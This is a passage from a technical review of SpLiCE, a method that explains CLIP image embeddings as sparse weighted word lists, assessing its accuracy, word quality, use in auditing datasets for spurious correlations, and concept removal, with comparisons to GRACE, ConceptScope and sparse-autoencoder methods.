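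Reconstructing the embeddings from 50 directions raised zero-shot accuracy from 84.8% to 85.5% on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, but lowered it from 81.2% to 78.1% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. On iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs, accuracy fell from an already poor 6.2% to 3.8%.

EZPC keeps its accuracy by using far more concepts than a person can read. On ImageNet with 100 classes, an average of 490 concepts per image contributed noticeably to the score. Agreement with CLIP rose with vocabulary size, from 69% with 250 concepts to 89% with 1,000 and 93% with all 4,751.

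EZPC's explanations show only the top-ranked concepts. Ozdemir and colleagues found that removing the ten largest contributions from each score changed the prediction for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten at random. The top ten therefore matter much more than other concepts, but for 83% of images the concepts the reader doesn't see are enough to give the same prediction.

Sparsity need not reduce classification accuracy if CLIP learns it from the start. *Sparse CLIP* trained a CLIP model whose embeddings are mostly zeros and compared it with an ordinary one. The sparse model was 0.5 points more accurate on average across six zero-shot benchmarks, and 0.7 points more accurate across six with fine-grained classes. So part of SpLiCE's loss of accuracy probably comes from describing the embeddings of an already trained CLIP with word vectors that CLIP did not learn for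 this purpose. The sparse model was worse than the ordinary one at matching photographs with captions, possibly because it mostly represents the main subject of each picture.

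## How well the chosen words describe the image

Accuracy and prediction agreement measure only the rebuilt vector, and different lists of words can rebuild almost the same vector. To check the words themselves, we have to compare them with something else, such as captions, people's ratings or the image.

### Comparing the words with captions

Bhalla and colleagues compared SpLiCE's words with COCO's human-written captions. They removed filler words such as "the" from each caption, embedded the remaining words with CLIP, and computed the Hausdorff distance between those words and all the concepts with nonzero weights. For two sets of words A and B, this is

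max( maxₐ min_b d(a, b), max_b minₐ d(a, b) ).

For every word, we measure the distance to its nearest match in the other set, then keep the largest of these distances. Suppose the caption words are "dog" and "lawn" and the list is "puppy", "grass" and "fence". If "puppy" is 0.1 from "dog", "grass" is 0.1 from "lawn", and "fence" is 0.6 from its nearest caption word, the distance is 0.6, and the two good matches don't affect it. The penalty for "fence" is also the same whether the image has no fence or has one that the caption writer didn't mention.

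Yu and colleagues, whose competing method sorts embeddings into clusters with keywords, repeated the test using the nouns and verbs in COCO's captions. They reported one minus the distance, so higher scores are better.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SpLiCE | 0.655 |
| SpLiCE with negative weights allowed | 0.635 |
| 500 clusters, 3 keywords each | 0.644 |
| 500 clusters, 5 keywords each | 0.657 |
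| 500 clusters, 10 keywords each | 0.673 |
| 70 clusters, 10 keywords each | 0.670 |

The clusters clearly outperform SpLiCE only when each has ten keywords, and they do worse than SpLiCE with three. Reducing the number of clusters from 500 to 70 hardly changes the score, although 70 clusters must describe photographs much more coarsely. The score therefore depends little on how precise the descriptions are.

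It is also hard to tell whether 0.655 is a good score, because neither group reports a score for randomly chosen words. The antonym results imply that the average similarity between two vocabulary words is about 0.67 before centering. If Yu and colleagues used cosine similarity between uncentered embeddings, which they don't specify, then the worst-matched word is typically about as similar to its nearest counterpart as two random words are to each other. The test is more useful for comparing versions of SpLiCE than for judging whether its lists are accurate.

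### Ratings by people

Bhalla and colleagues also ran a user study in which they showed people 20 randomly chosen ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly. Each image came with explanations from two methods, each listing the six most important concepts. The participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on relevance to the image, relevance to the model's prediction, and informativeness.

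The two baselines were IP-OMP and label-free concept bottleneck models, which also take their concepts from a language model. People significantly preferred SpLiCE for relevance to the image and informativeness, at a threshold of p = 0.01. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that people significantly preferred it for relevance to the prediction, and they do not state how many people took part.

SpLiCE has an advantage when people rate how well the words fit the picture, because it reconstructs the image embedding, while the baselines select concepts that help to predict a class. The result is still useful, since SpLiCE needed neither a trained classifier nor concepts written for ImageNet's classes.

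However, the ratings show only that the words look plausible. A captioning program with no access to CLIP's embedding could score just as well. The study also left out misclassified images, where people would most need an explanation and could be most misled by a plausible list. A stricter study would give people the word lists for some images and test whether they could predict the model's answers on new images.

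### Signs, close-ups and nouns

Some of SpLiCE's words describe things that a caption might omit. Bhalla and colleagues show the seven heaviest concepts for each of six COCO photographs. One list includes the text on a sign, another includes "macro shot" for a close-up, and a third includes "blackandwhite bw" for a picture without color. They conclude from the sign example that CLIP prioritises text over objects. One photograph is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it shows that CLIP can encode text in a picture strongly enough for SpLiCE to recover it.

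Most of the words in SpLiCE's lists are nouns. Verbs and adjectives are rarer and have smaller weights when they appear. Bhalla and colleagues infer that both CLIP and the decompositions are centered on objects.

The vocabulary probably contributes to this too, because the most common words and phrases in web captions are likely to be mostly nouns. Whatever the cause, a list without "running" is only weak evidence that nobody in the picture is running.

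### Words with no visible basis

Yu and colleagues give the most striking examples of poorly chosen words. For a photograph of a person holding a laptop, the five concepts they show for SpLiCE are "protester" (0.061), "rooftop" (0.041), "chimney" (0.038), "hvac" (0.033) and "roofing" (0.030). They call such terms hallucinated or overly generic. Their own method gave "laptop", "computer", "table", "people" and "man" for the same photograph.

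Four of SpLiCE's five words are about roofs and buildings, so they probably reflect one thing in the embedding rather than being four unrelated mistakes. CLIP may encode something in the background as a roof. More seriously, "laptop" is missing from the displayed words, even though it is common and had the largest weight, 0.119, in another example.

Other lists are wrong in more understandable ways. For a picture that the competing method described with "teddy", "bear" and "child", SpLiCE's words included "babies", "monkeys" and "koala". For a bowl of fruit, SpLiCE's words were "fruits", "fruit", "vitamin", "platter", "diet" and "produce". These are correct or closely associated, but none names a specific fruit.

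Yu and colleagues chose these examples to show the advantages of their own method, and Bhalla and colleagues also chose the examples in their paper, so we can't infer from either set how often SpLiCE makes such mistakes. Measuring the error rate would require people to check every word in the lists for a random sample of images, and no published study seems to have done this.

Part of the problem may lie in CLIP. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP's similarity scores show that part of an object is visible. It compared pictures of the same class with the part in and out of view, such as birds with visible or hidden tails, and added pictures of a second class that lacks the part.

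On bird photographs, the average similarity to the name of the part, multiplied by 100, was 15.58 when the part was visible and 15.61 when it was not. For the second class, it was 12.73. Pictures without the part had the higher average in 50% of comparisons for birds, and in 40% for both ImageNet and a collection of monuments. We would expect 50% if the scores contained no information about the part.

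CLIP therefore seems to encode "tail" largely because the picture shows an animal that has one. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures without the part had many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. But when they kept only the image encoder's contributions that best matched the part's location, detection improved only slightly. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.53 to 0.60 on the three datasets.

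Those tests didn't include SpLiCE, but it uses the same image and text embeddings. Its penalty can remove a word that repeats another, but it doesn't show whether "chimney" entered the embedding because of a chimney or a roof. Names of parts and accessories are probably less reliable than names of whole objects, since CLIP did separate the two classes.

One way to check a chosen word is to find which part of the image supports it. Peirone and colleagues did this for GRACE on a different model, TIPSv2, whose embeddings of small image patches are also aligned with text. On scenes where annotators had labelled every pixel, GRACE located concepts better than a method based on a sparse autoencoder (an average precision of 0.482 compared with 0.399). This check can't be applied directly to CLIP, because its patch embeddings are not aligned with text.

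### Comparing videos by their words

If the words describe what people notice, two videos that people consider similar should have similar word lists. Peirone and colleagues tested this on ConVisBench, the set of video pairs with human similarity ratings that they also used to compare vocabularies. They embedded the videos with the Perception Encoder, a newer CLIP-like model, and compared the concept weights of the two videos in each pair. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

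| Aspect people rated | SpLiCE weights | GRACE weights |
|---|---|---|
| Main action | 51.3 | 54.0 |
| Main subjects | 47.7 | 60.9 |
| Main objects | 62.1 | 58.6 |
| Location | 43.7 | 56.3 |
| Order of actions | 49.5 | 51.6 |
| Average | 50.9 | 56.3 |

SpLiCE does better than GRACE on objects, which fits its tendency to choose nouns, but much worse on subjects and locations. One likely reason for the worse results is that comparing weights treats "kitchen" and "kitchen pantry" as entirely different words. Correlated words can replace each other in SpLiCE's solutions, so it can choose "kitchen" for one room and "kitchen pantry" for a similar one, while GRACE's training encourages similar videos to have similar lists.

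SpLiCE reaches a correlation of 49.5 for the order of actions even though a list of weights contains no order, presumably because videos that are alike in one way are often alike in others. The scores therefore measure the videos' general resemblance more than how well the weights capture each aspect.

GRACE's average lead of 5.4 points is also smaller than the effect of changing its vocabulary, which moved its score between 42.1 and 56.3. SpLiCE scores higher than GRACE if we compare the rebuilt embeddings instead of the weights. When Peirone and colleagues matched each rebuilt video embedding with the caption of the other video, the average correlation was 44.7 for SpLiCE and 41.5 for GRACE.

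The activity classifiers that needed so many more of SpLiCE's concepts than GRACE's also show whether each activity has its own characteristic words. Peirone and colleagues trained them on about 27,000 clips of the 25 most common activities. Two scores measure how concepts and activities match up:

- Disentanglement is 100 if each concept helps to predict only one activity, and 0 if it helps to predict all of them equally.
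- Completeness is 100 if a single concept is enough to predict each activity, and 0 if every concept contributes equally.

| Measure | SpLiCE | GRACE without activity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Concepts used by the classifiers | 633.2 | 28.5 |
| Disentanglement | 8.9 | 53.4 |
| Completeness | 18.3 | 93.8 |

The classifiers used 633 concepts, but the list for a single video is much shorter, at about 40 words in related tests. Low disentanglement is not always a fault, because a word like "knife" belongs in videos of both cooking and woodcarving. A decomposition that used "knife" only for cooking would score higher on disentanglement but describe woodcarving worse.

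A comparison at equal numbers of concepts would show whether SpLiCE's higher precision depends on the hundreds of extra words.

Peirone and colleagues also removed the concept with the largest weight from some lists, rescaled the other weights and compared the videos again. With SpLiCE, the similarity between the two videos in a pair dropped sharply, even though they still shared a location or subject. With GRACE, it barely changed. They conclude that SpLiCE relies too heavily on its first few concepts, but they show this only for a handful of pairs.

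A sharp drop can also result from having little repetition. Suppose two lists each give half their weight to "kitchen" and share no other words. Deleting "kitchen" from both reduces their overlap from 50% to zero. If both lists instead spread that weight evenly over the same five near-synonyms, deleting one of them and rescaling would reduce the overlap only to 44%. The second pair of lists is more robust even though it doesn't describe the images any better.

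Peirone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with human ratings is only a correlation. It doesn't establish that the model uses these concepts when it performs a task.

### Word lists before and after training a prompt

Kamiya and colleagues used SpLiCE to study how training a prompt with CoOp changes its text embedding. CoOp replaces the words "A photo of a" in a class prompt with vectors tuned on labelled images, and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. They tuned prompts on 16 images per class for 11 datasets, which raised accuracy on all of them, then decomposed each class's text embedding before and after tuning.

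On average, 1.6 of the ten heaviest words stayed in the top ten, 6.8 fell below 100th place, and as many rose from below 100th place into the top ten. Even on the most stable dataset, which contains breeds of cats and dogs, only 3.1 of the ten words stayed.

The words that stayed near the top usually made sense, but many of the new ones did not. For the class "watch", "watches" and "smartwatch" stayed, while "wrist" fell and "bathtub" rose. For "tiramisu", "desserts" and "cappuccino" stayed, while "mousse" fell and "spinach" rose. "Baseman" rose both for farmland in satellite images and for a texture called "lined". Such a word might reflect something that tuned prompts have in common and that is unrelated to either class.

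Datasets with larger changes in their word weights also tended to have larger gains in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64. This is suggestive at best, because there are only 11 datasets and the satellite images are an extreme case on both measures.

Kamiya and colleagues offer a geometric reason why training might favor words unlike the original prompt. Let f be an image embedding, z the embedding of its class prompt and c the vector of a word. The effect of adding a little of c to the prompt on its similarity to the image is proportional to

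f · c − (f · z)(z · c).

If c points in the same direction as z, the two terms cancel, because adding c does not change the prompt's direction. If instead f · z is 0.25 and c has a similarity of 0.2 to the image and 0 to the prompt, the result is 0.2, so adding this word brings the prompt closer to the image. This explains why "farmland" might gain little from training, but not why "baseman" should gain. CoOp also adjusts the prompt's vectors, not the word weights.

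Kamiya and colleagues report no control for swaps between correlated words, so they can't separate these swaps from real changes in the prompts. One could measure the effect of such swaps by decomposing slightly altered copies of the original prompt, or by training the same prompt several times from different random starting points. If the resulting word lists also had only one or two words in common, one could infer little about training from the turnover.

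Their weak penalty, which gave about 450 words per trained prompt, may also have made the rankings less stable. The rebuilt embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals, but this was with the whole list of words and the text mean added back. They did not measure how well the top ten words alone rebuild the prompt.

### What a top-ten list supports

A top-ten list is good evidence of a picture's main subject when several of the heaviest words agree, as "fruits", "fruit" and "produce" do. A single word with a small weight is only a reason to look at the picture. For example, "hvac" at 0.033 isn't enough to show that CLIP detected an air conditioner. CLIP may also have detected the laptop even though "laptop" is missing from the top ten, since it may appear further down or under another name.

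The top ten words may account for most of the sum if the full list has 15 words, but they are a small selection if it has 450. Anyone who publishes only the top words should therefore also give the length of the full list and rebuild the embedding from the published words alone. If CLIP then classifies the image differently, those words are not enough to explain its original prediction.

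## Auditing datasets and finding spurious correlations

SpLiCE is useful for auditing datasets because a word that appears in the lists of hundreds of images from one class probably reflects something those images have in common. An odd word in a single image's list may be an accident of the solver. The main use is to look for spurious correlations, which are features that often appear with a class in a dataset without defining it, such as desert with camels. A classifier trained on that dataset may learn to recognise the desert instead of the camel.

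### Averaging the weights

An audit has four steps:

1. Decompose every image with the same vocabulary, image mean and penalty.
2. Average each concept's weight over each group of images, counting a missing concept as zero. The groups can be classes, training and test splits, or years.
3. Compare the averages, and note the concepts that differ most between groups or rank surprisingly high in one of them.
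4. Look at the images with the largest weights for those concepts, and at some images without them.

The audit needs labels for the groups but not for the suspected feature, so nobody has to think of swimwear or deserts in advance. It also examines the training data directly. Methods that instead look for a trained classifier's mistakes can miss a bias, as Choi and Lim (2025) point out in *ConceptScope*. If the birds in the training set are mostly over the ocean and the test set has no birds anywhere else, the classifier makes no mistakes that would reveal the bias.

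The averages can also show what a label means in practice. Bhalla and colleagues found that "cupcake" was the second most common concept in ImageNet's bakery class, and 7 of the 50 photographs they checked were close-ups of cupcakes. The balloon class had "parachute" and "flying" among its top concepts because its pictures show hot-air balloons rather than party balloons.

If a concept's average weight across a dataset is 0.02, every image might have a weight of 0.02, or a tenth of the images might have a weight of 0.2 and the rest zero. The second pattern suggests a distinct subset, such as images of cupcakes. An audit should therefore also report the share of images in which the concept has a nonzero weight.

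### Swimwear, deserts and lilacs

The best-documented case is CIFAR100, which has 600 small images in each class. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the class "woman" and found "bra" and "swimwear" among its ten most common concepts. In the class "man", the only clothing words among the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then combined the weights of "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear" and found that these concepts were much more likely to be active for women, in both the training and test images.

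They also looked through the 100 test images in the class and found that at least 8 showed women in bikinis, so a concept can reach the top ten without appearing in most of the images. The count shows that the words describe something real. Confirming the difference between women and men by hand would also require a count for the men, because the vector for "bra" is probably closer to images of women than to images of men, whatever they are wearing.

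In the same dataset, "desert" had higher weights for camels than for kangaroos. Bhalla and colleagues report a similar link between monarch butterflies and lilac flowers. These correlations aren't necessarily faults in the data, since camels do live in deserts. But the link between camels and deserts becomes a problem when someone uses a classifier trained on these pictures to recognise camels in a zoo.

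### Comparing splits and years

The Waterbirds dataset allows a stricter test because its makers built in a known bias. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds. In the training split, 95% of landbirds are on land and 95% of waterbirds are on water. In the validation and test splits, each class is divided evenly between the two backgrounds.

The heaviest concept for landbirds in the training split was "bamboo". Bhalla and colleagues give its average weight in each split:

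| Class | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 0.0196 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Waterbirds | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

These averages follow the backgrounds closely. Landbirds are on land 1.9 times as often in training as in the test split, and their average "bamboo" weight is 1.96 times as high. Waterbirds are on land one tenth as often in training, and their average "bamboo" weight is about 0.09 times as high. So when the vocabulary can name a feature, the average weight can be almost proportional to how common the feature is.

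To compare two splits as a whole, Bhalla and colleagues subtracted one split's average weights from the other's and took the length of the resulting vector. For landbirds, this distance was 0.0182 between training and either validation or test, but only 0.005 between validation and test. For waterbirds, it was 0.0229 between training and validation, 0.0188 between training and test, and 0.009 between validation and test. If the length is Euclidean, "bamboo" accounts for about 28% of the squared distance between the training and validation landbirds, so most of the shift comes from other words.

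A distance of 0.0182 is hard to interpret without a baseline. In Waterbirds, the distance between validation and test provides one, because those splits have the same balance and differ only by chance. For other datasets, one could pool the images of both splits, divide them at random many times, and count how often the distance is at least as large as the observed one. The same check would help with single concepts, since some of the 15,000 will differ between any two groups by chance.

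The procedure also works for changes over time. Stanford Cars has photographs of cars from model years 1991 to 2012. For each year, Bhalla and colleagues divided the weights of "convertible" and "yellow" by the total weight and compared the results with the actual shares of convertibles and yellow cars. The curves generally matched, including a rise in brightly colored sports cars in the early 2000s. The weights have no meaningful unit, so they can show that yellow cars became more common in the dataset but not what percentage was yellow. They also reflect the photographs in the dataset, not the cars on the road. If the dataset has few models from a given year, one yellow sports car could produce a peak.

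### In the pictures or in CLIP?

A word may have a high average weight because the pictures show what it names, or because CLIP learned from captions to associate it with what they show. The clearest example of the second is "doll", which had a high average weight for ImageNet's kimono pictures although none of them showed a doll. Someone relying on the word list to audit the dataset would have wrongly reported dolls in those pictures.

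Place names are harder to judge. The top concepts for ImageNet's two elephant classes included "jungle", "kerala" and "africa", which Bhalla and colleagues interpret as information about the backgrounds. A photograph can show a jungle, but it doesn't usually show that it was taken in Kerala. CLIP may have learned that captions of Indian elephants often mention Kerala.

Peirone and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with GRACE. Besides "tokyo" for rickshaws, it gave the most weight to "volcano", "chile", "view towards" and "indonesia" for ImageNet's volcanoes, which they describe as a strong correlation between things and locations. Like "tokyo", "chile" could come from the photographs, CLIP or GRACE's own training. Decomposing the same pictures with SpLiCE would help rule out GRACE's training. To tell the other two apart, we would need to know where the photographs were taken.

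For visible features, one can sort the images of a class by hand, for example into camels in a desert and camels in a zoo. If "desert" has a high weight only for the first group, the word describes the background. If it also has a high weight for the zoo camels, some of that weight comes from CLIP associating camels with deserts. Even a few dozen images of each kind would be informative.

In the Waterbirds test split, landbirds and waterbirds are on land equally often by design, but "bamboo" still has an average weight of 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds. The share of land backgrounds cannot explain this difference of 0.002. The difference in the training split is 0.0189, about ten times as large, so nearly all of it comes from the data.

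Evidence of bias in CLIP can be ambiguous. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Jialu Wang and others searched 1,000 COCO photographs with gender-neutral queries. On average, about 6.4 of the top ten results showed men. This would be a bias in CLIP if half the photographs of people in the collection showed men, but an unbiased search would give the same result if 64% of them did.

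Editing the images is a more direct test of what a model relies on. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to separate melanomas from other skin lesions, using embeddings from a CLIP model for skin photographs. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find which features the classifier depended on. Two of the most influential features responded to a red or pink hue in the background. The classifier had learned to treat red as a sign that a lesion was not a melanoma. When the researchers added red to the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

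Averaged word weights alone can show that a feature goes with a class, but not whether a classifier uses that feature. Across several kinds of misleading images, Dreyer and colleagues found that spurious correlations affected zero-shot classification with text less than linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings. A bias found in a dataset therefore matters mainly to people who train on that dataset, and less to people who use CLIP without further training.

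### Patterns without a word

Dreyer and colleagues object that methods with a fixed list of concepts tend to miss unexpected and spurious features, the ones an auditor most needs to find. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features on CLIP and tried to label each feature with a class name from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Many features had no good match, including some for clip art, video game graphics and maps of US states.

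The strength of the objection depends on the vocabulary. A list of object classes has no entry for clip art, but "clipart" is common in web captions, so SpLiCE's vocabulary may well include it. The objection is stronger for features that captions don't mention. Suppose one hospital treats the sickest patients, and its scanner leaves a faint mark in the corner of every X-ray. A classifier could learn to predict illness from the mark. SpLiCE would have to express the mark with whatever words lie nearby in the embedding space, and might omit it altogether because of the ℓ1 penalty. The reddish background in the skin photographs is an intermediate case. Any reasonable vocabulary includes "red", but the word could equally refer to the lesion, where redness may be a legitimate sign of disease.

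The filter on the captions makes explicit content harder to find. An auditor can also miss a bias when SpLiCE spreads it over near-synonyms, because each word then has a small average weight. Adding up the weights of related words helps, as with the four words for swimwear and underwear, but choosing which words to add requires either suspecting a particular bias or grouping the vocabulary automatically.

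### Sorting features automatically

With SpLiCE, the auditor must also decide which words are spurious. "Stripes" and "grazing" may both have high averages for zebras, but only the stripes help define a zebra. Choi and Lim's method, ConceptScope, is designed to make this distinction automatically. It uses a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's representations of image patches, so it can locate each feature in the picture. GPT-4o writes a short description of each feature for human readers, but ConceptScope doesn't use these descriptions to sort the features.

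For a feature c and a class y, ConceptScope covers up the part of each image where c is active and measures how similar the rest is to the class name. It then does the reverse, keeping only that part. This gives two scores, averaged over the images of the class:

N = similarity of the full image / similarity with c covered

S = similarity with only c visible / similarity of the full image

Suppose a photograph of a sea turtle on a beach has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea turtle". The similarity is 0.20 with the shell covered and 0.27 with only the shell visible, so N is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, S is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, and their average is 1.2. For the sand, the similarities are 0.29 and 0.18, which give an average of 0.82. Features whose average is far enough above the mean for the class count as defining features, and the rest count as context. A context feature counts as a bias if its average activation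 in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean of the other context features.

The sorting uses similarities from CLIP, so it depends on CLIP's associations. If CLIP associates sand with turtles, covering the sand lowers the similarity more, and the method may treat sand as part of the turtle. The threshold for a bias compares a feature only with other features in the same class, so something common throughout the dataset could count as a bias in every class.

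ConceptScope found that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. It also found links between mannequins and necklaces, bridegrooms and East Asian settings, and, in a dataset of scenes, ice rinks and New York City. It found an average of 2.45 biases per class.

Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on datasets with known biases. For each bias, they retrieved the ten test images in which the corresponding feature was most active and counted how many really had it. ConceptScope and two earlier methods all scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA. On three versions of NICO++, which has more kinds of background, ConceptScope scored 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. The comparison did not include SpLiCE.

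SpLiCE has been criticised for being limited to predefined gender categories and for requiring people to specify what counts as a bias. The first criticism is too strong, since the camel, landbird and car examples have nothing to do with gender. The second is fair, though a person judging a list of words can also notice when it is unclear whether a word indicates a bias. For example, "Africa" might reflect a spurious background cue in elephant images or help identify the species.

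ConceptScope also provides a way to check whether models are likely to depend on a bias. Choi and Lim divided ImageNet's validation images into four groups, according to whether the defining features and the bias features were stronger or weaker than average for the class, and measured the accuracy of 34 classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest when both were strong and lower when only the defining features were. This is consistent with the classifiers using the background, although images with unusual backgrounds may also be harder for other reasons. The check doesn't require a sparse autoencoder, so one could form the same groups from SpLiCE's weights.

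No independent group seems to have published an audit of a dataset with SpLiCE. Others have applied it to location encoders and trained text prompts, but those studies examined models. The evidence for SpLiCE as an auditing tool therefore comes from its developers, who mostly used well-known datasets and already knew about the bias in one of them, Waterbirds.

### Setting weights to zero

Once an audit has found an unwanted concept, we can try to remove it by setting its weight to zero and rebuilding the embedding from the remaining words. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They imagined a face recognition system that should ignore glasses, and used gender classification as a stand-in for that task. They removed glasses in two ways, by setting the weights of the glasses concepts to zero in the decompositions and by doing the same in a trained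 linear classifier (a probe).

| Classifier | Glasses | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original embedding | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE without glasses | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Probe without glasses | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The removal is selective, because accuracy on glasses falls much more than accuracy on gender. It is also incomplete. Bhalla and colleagues put random guessing at 0.50 accuracy, so the zero-shot classifier keeps half of its advantage over chance, and the probe keeps about a quarter.

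The meaning of the 0.69 accuracy depends on how many people in the test images wear glasses. In CelebA as a whole, only about 6.5% do, so a classifier that always answered "no glasses" would be right 93.5% of the time. If the test images had the same proportion, even the original embeddings would do worse than that. An accuracy of 0.69 would mean that the classifier got 31% of the images wrong, and people with glasses could account for at most 6.5 points of that. The rest would be people without glasses whom it now classified as wearing them, which removing a concept should not cause. The quoted chance level suggests that the test used equal numbers of people with and without glasses, but separate error rates for the two groups would show which errors the classifier made.

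The loss in gender accuracy from removing glasses is probably small because glasses are only weak evidence of gender for CLIP-based classifiers. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that one such classifier's gender predictions on CelebA were associated with features for beards, blond hair and glasses. Strengthening the glasses feature moved the prediction moderately towards "male".

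### Why some of the concept remains

Removing a word from a decomposition can leave part of its concept behind in related words. In the dog-on-grass example with λ = 0.1, the decomposition is 0.755 "puppy" plus 0.289 "grass", which add up to (0.725, 0.5), where the second coordinate represents grass. Setting the weight of "grass" to zero leaves (0.725, 0.211), so 42% of the grass component remains because the vector for "puppy" contains some of it. Similarly, after removing "glasses", information about glasses could remain in words such as "lenses", "librarian" or "professor".

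Deleting "grass" from the vocabulary and solving again makes this worse. The solver raises the weight of "puppy" to 0.836 to make up for the missing word, and the second number rises to 0.234. Solving again is a good way to test whether an explanation depends on a particular word, but it removes information poorly, and solving first and then setting the word's weight to zero works better.

Subtracting the rebuilt vector's whole component along "grass" is more thorough and leaves (0.725, 0). This also removes the part of every other word that overlaps with "grass", even if we want to keep it. A trained classifier might still recover the removed feature from its correlates. For example, if most people with glasses in a dataset are older, the classifier can predict who wears them from "elderly" alone.

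Bhalla and colleagues tried to correct the bias in Waterbirds as well. They trained a probe on the decomposed images, then removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy for waterbirds on land, the group on which the probe did worst, rose from 0.48 to 0.60. Accuracy for landbirds on land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97.

The probe still misclassified about 40% of the waterbirds on land, probably in part because the removed words all describe land. In the training images, nearly all waterbirds were on water, so the probe presumably gives positive weight to words like "ocean" and "lake". An image of a duck in a forest has none of these words in its decomposition, so it still gets a lower waterbird score. Removing the words for water too might help more.

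### Other methods of removal

Two studies from 2025 tried the same task with learned directions. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt each embedding from 50 of their Varimax directions, leaving out those that matched descriptions of the background. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the image encoder's layers and switched off the features that were more active on images with the unwanted attribute than on images without it.

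The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the Waterbirds group where it did worst. Joseph and colleagues report two versions. In the strict version, they choose features that are good for both overall and worst-group accuracy. In the relaxed version, they allow a loss of up to 4% in the other groups.

| Method | Classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | Probe | 48% | 60% |
| Varimax directions | Zero-shot | 38.1% | 60.7% |
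| Sparse autoencoder, strict | Zero-shot | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder, relaxed | Zero-shot | 22.4% | 36.6% |

The Varimax method has the largest gain, 22.6 points. Almost all of it comes from removing directions, since rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the three studies started from different accuracies, and SpLiCE's result is for a trained probe, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. A fair comparison would use the same CLIP model, prompts and classifier.

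The results on other datasets are less impressive. On CelebA, Zhao and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 74.2% to 75.1%, but it was already 74.9% with the rebuilt embeddings before they removed anything. On iWildCam, overall accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%, but accuracy averaged across classes was only 0.6%. The dataset has 182 classes, so always guessing the same one would give 0.55%. Overall accuracy may have risen only because the classifier chose a common class more often after the removal.

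Joseph and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 77.8% to 81.1% by suppressing features for blond hair in a gender classifier. The accuracies they report for this group are all multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group has 180 images and the gain is six images. Switching off the encoder's ordinary neurons in the same way helped less, reaching 78.9% at best.

All three groups knew which bias they wanted to remove. Joseph and colleagues also needed labels to divide the training images into those with and without blond hair or a water background. With SpLiCE, a person can choose "bamboo" and "forest" from a list of words and remove them without labelling any backgrounds. However, a background feature that no word in the list describes would stay in the embedding.
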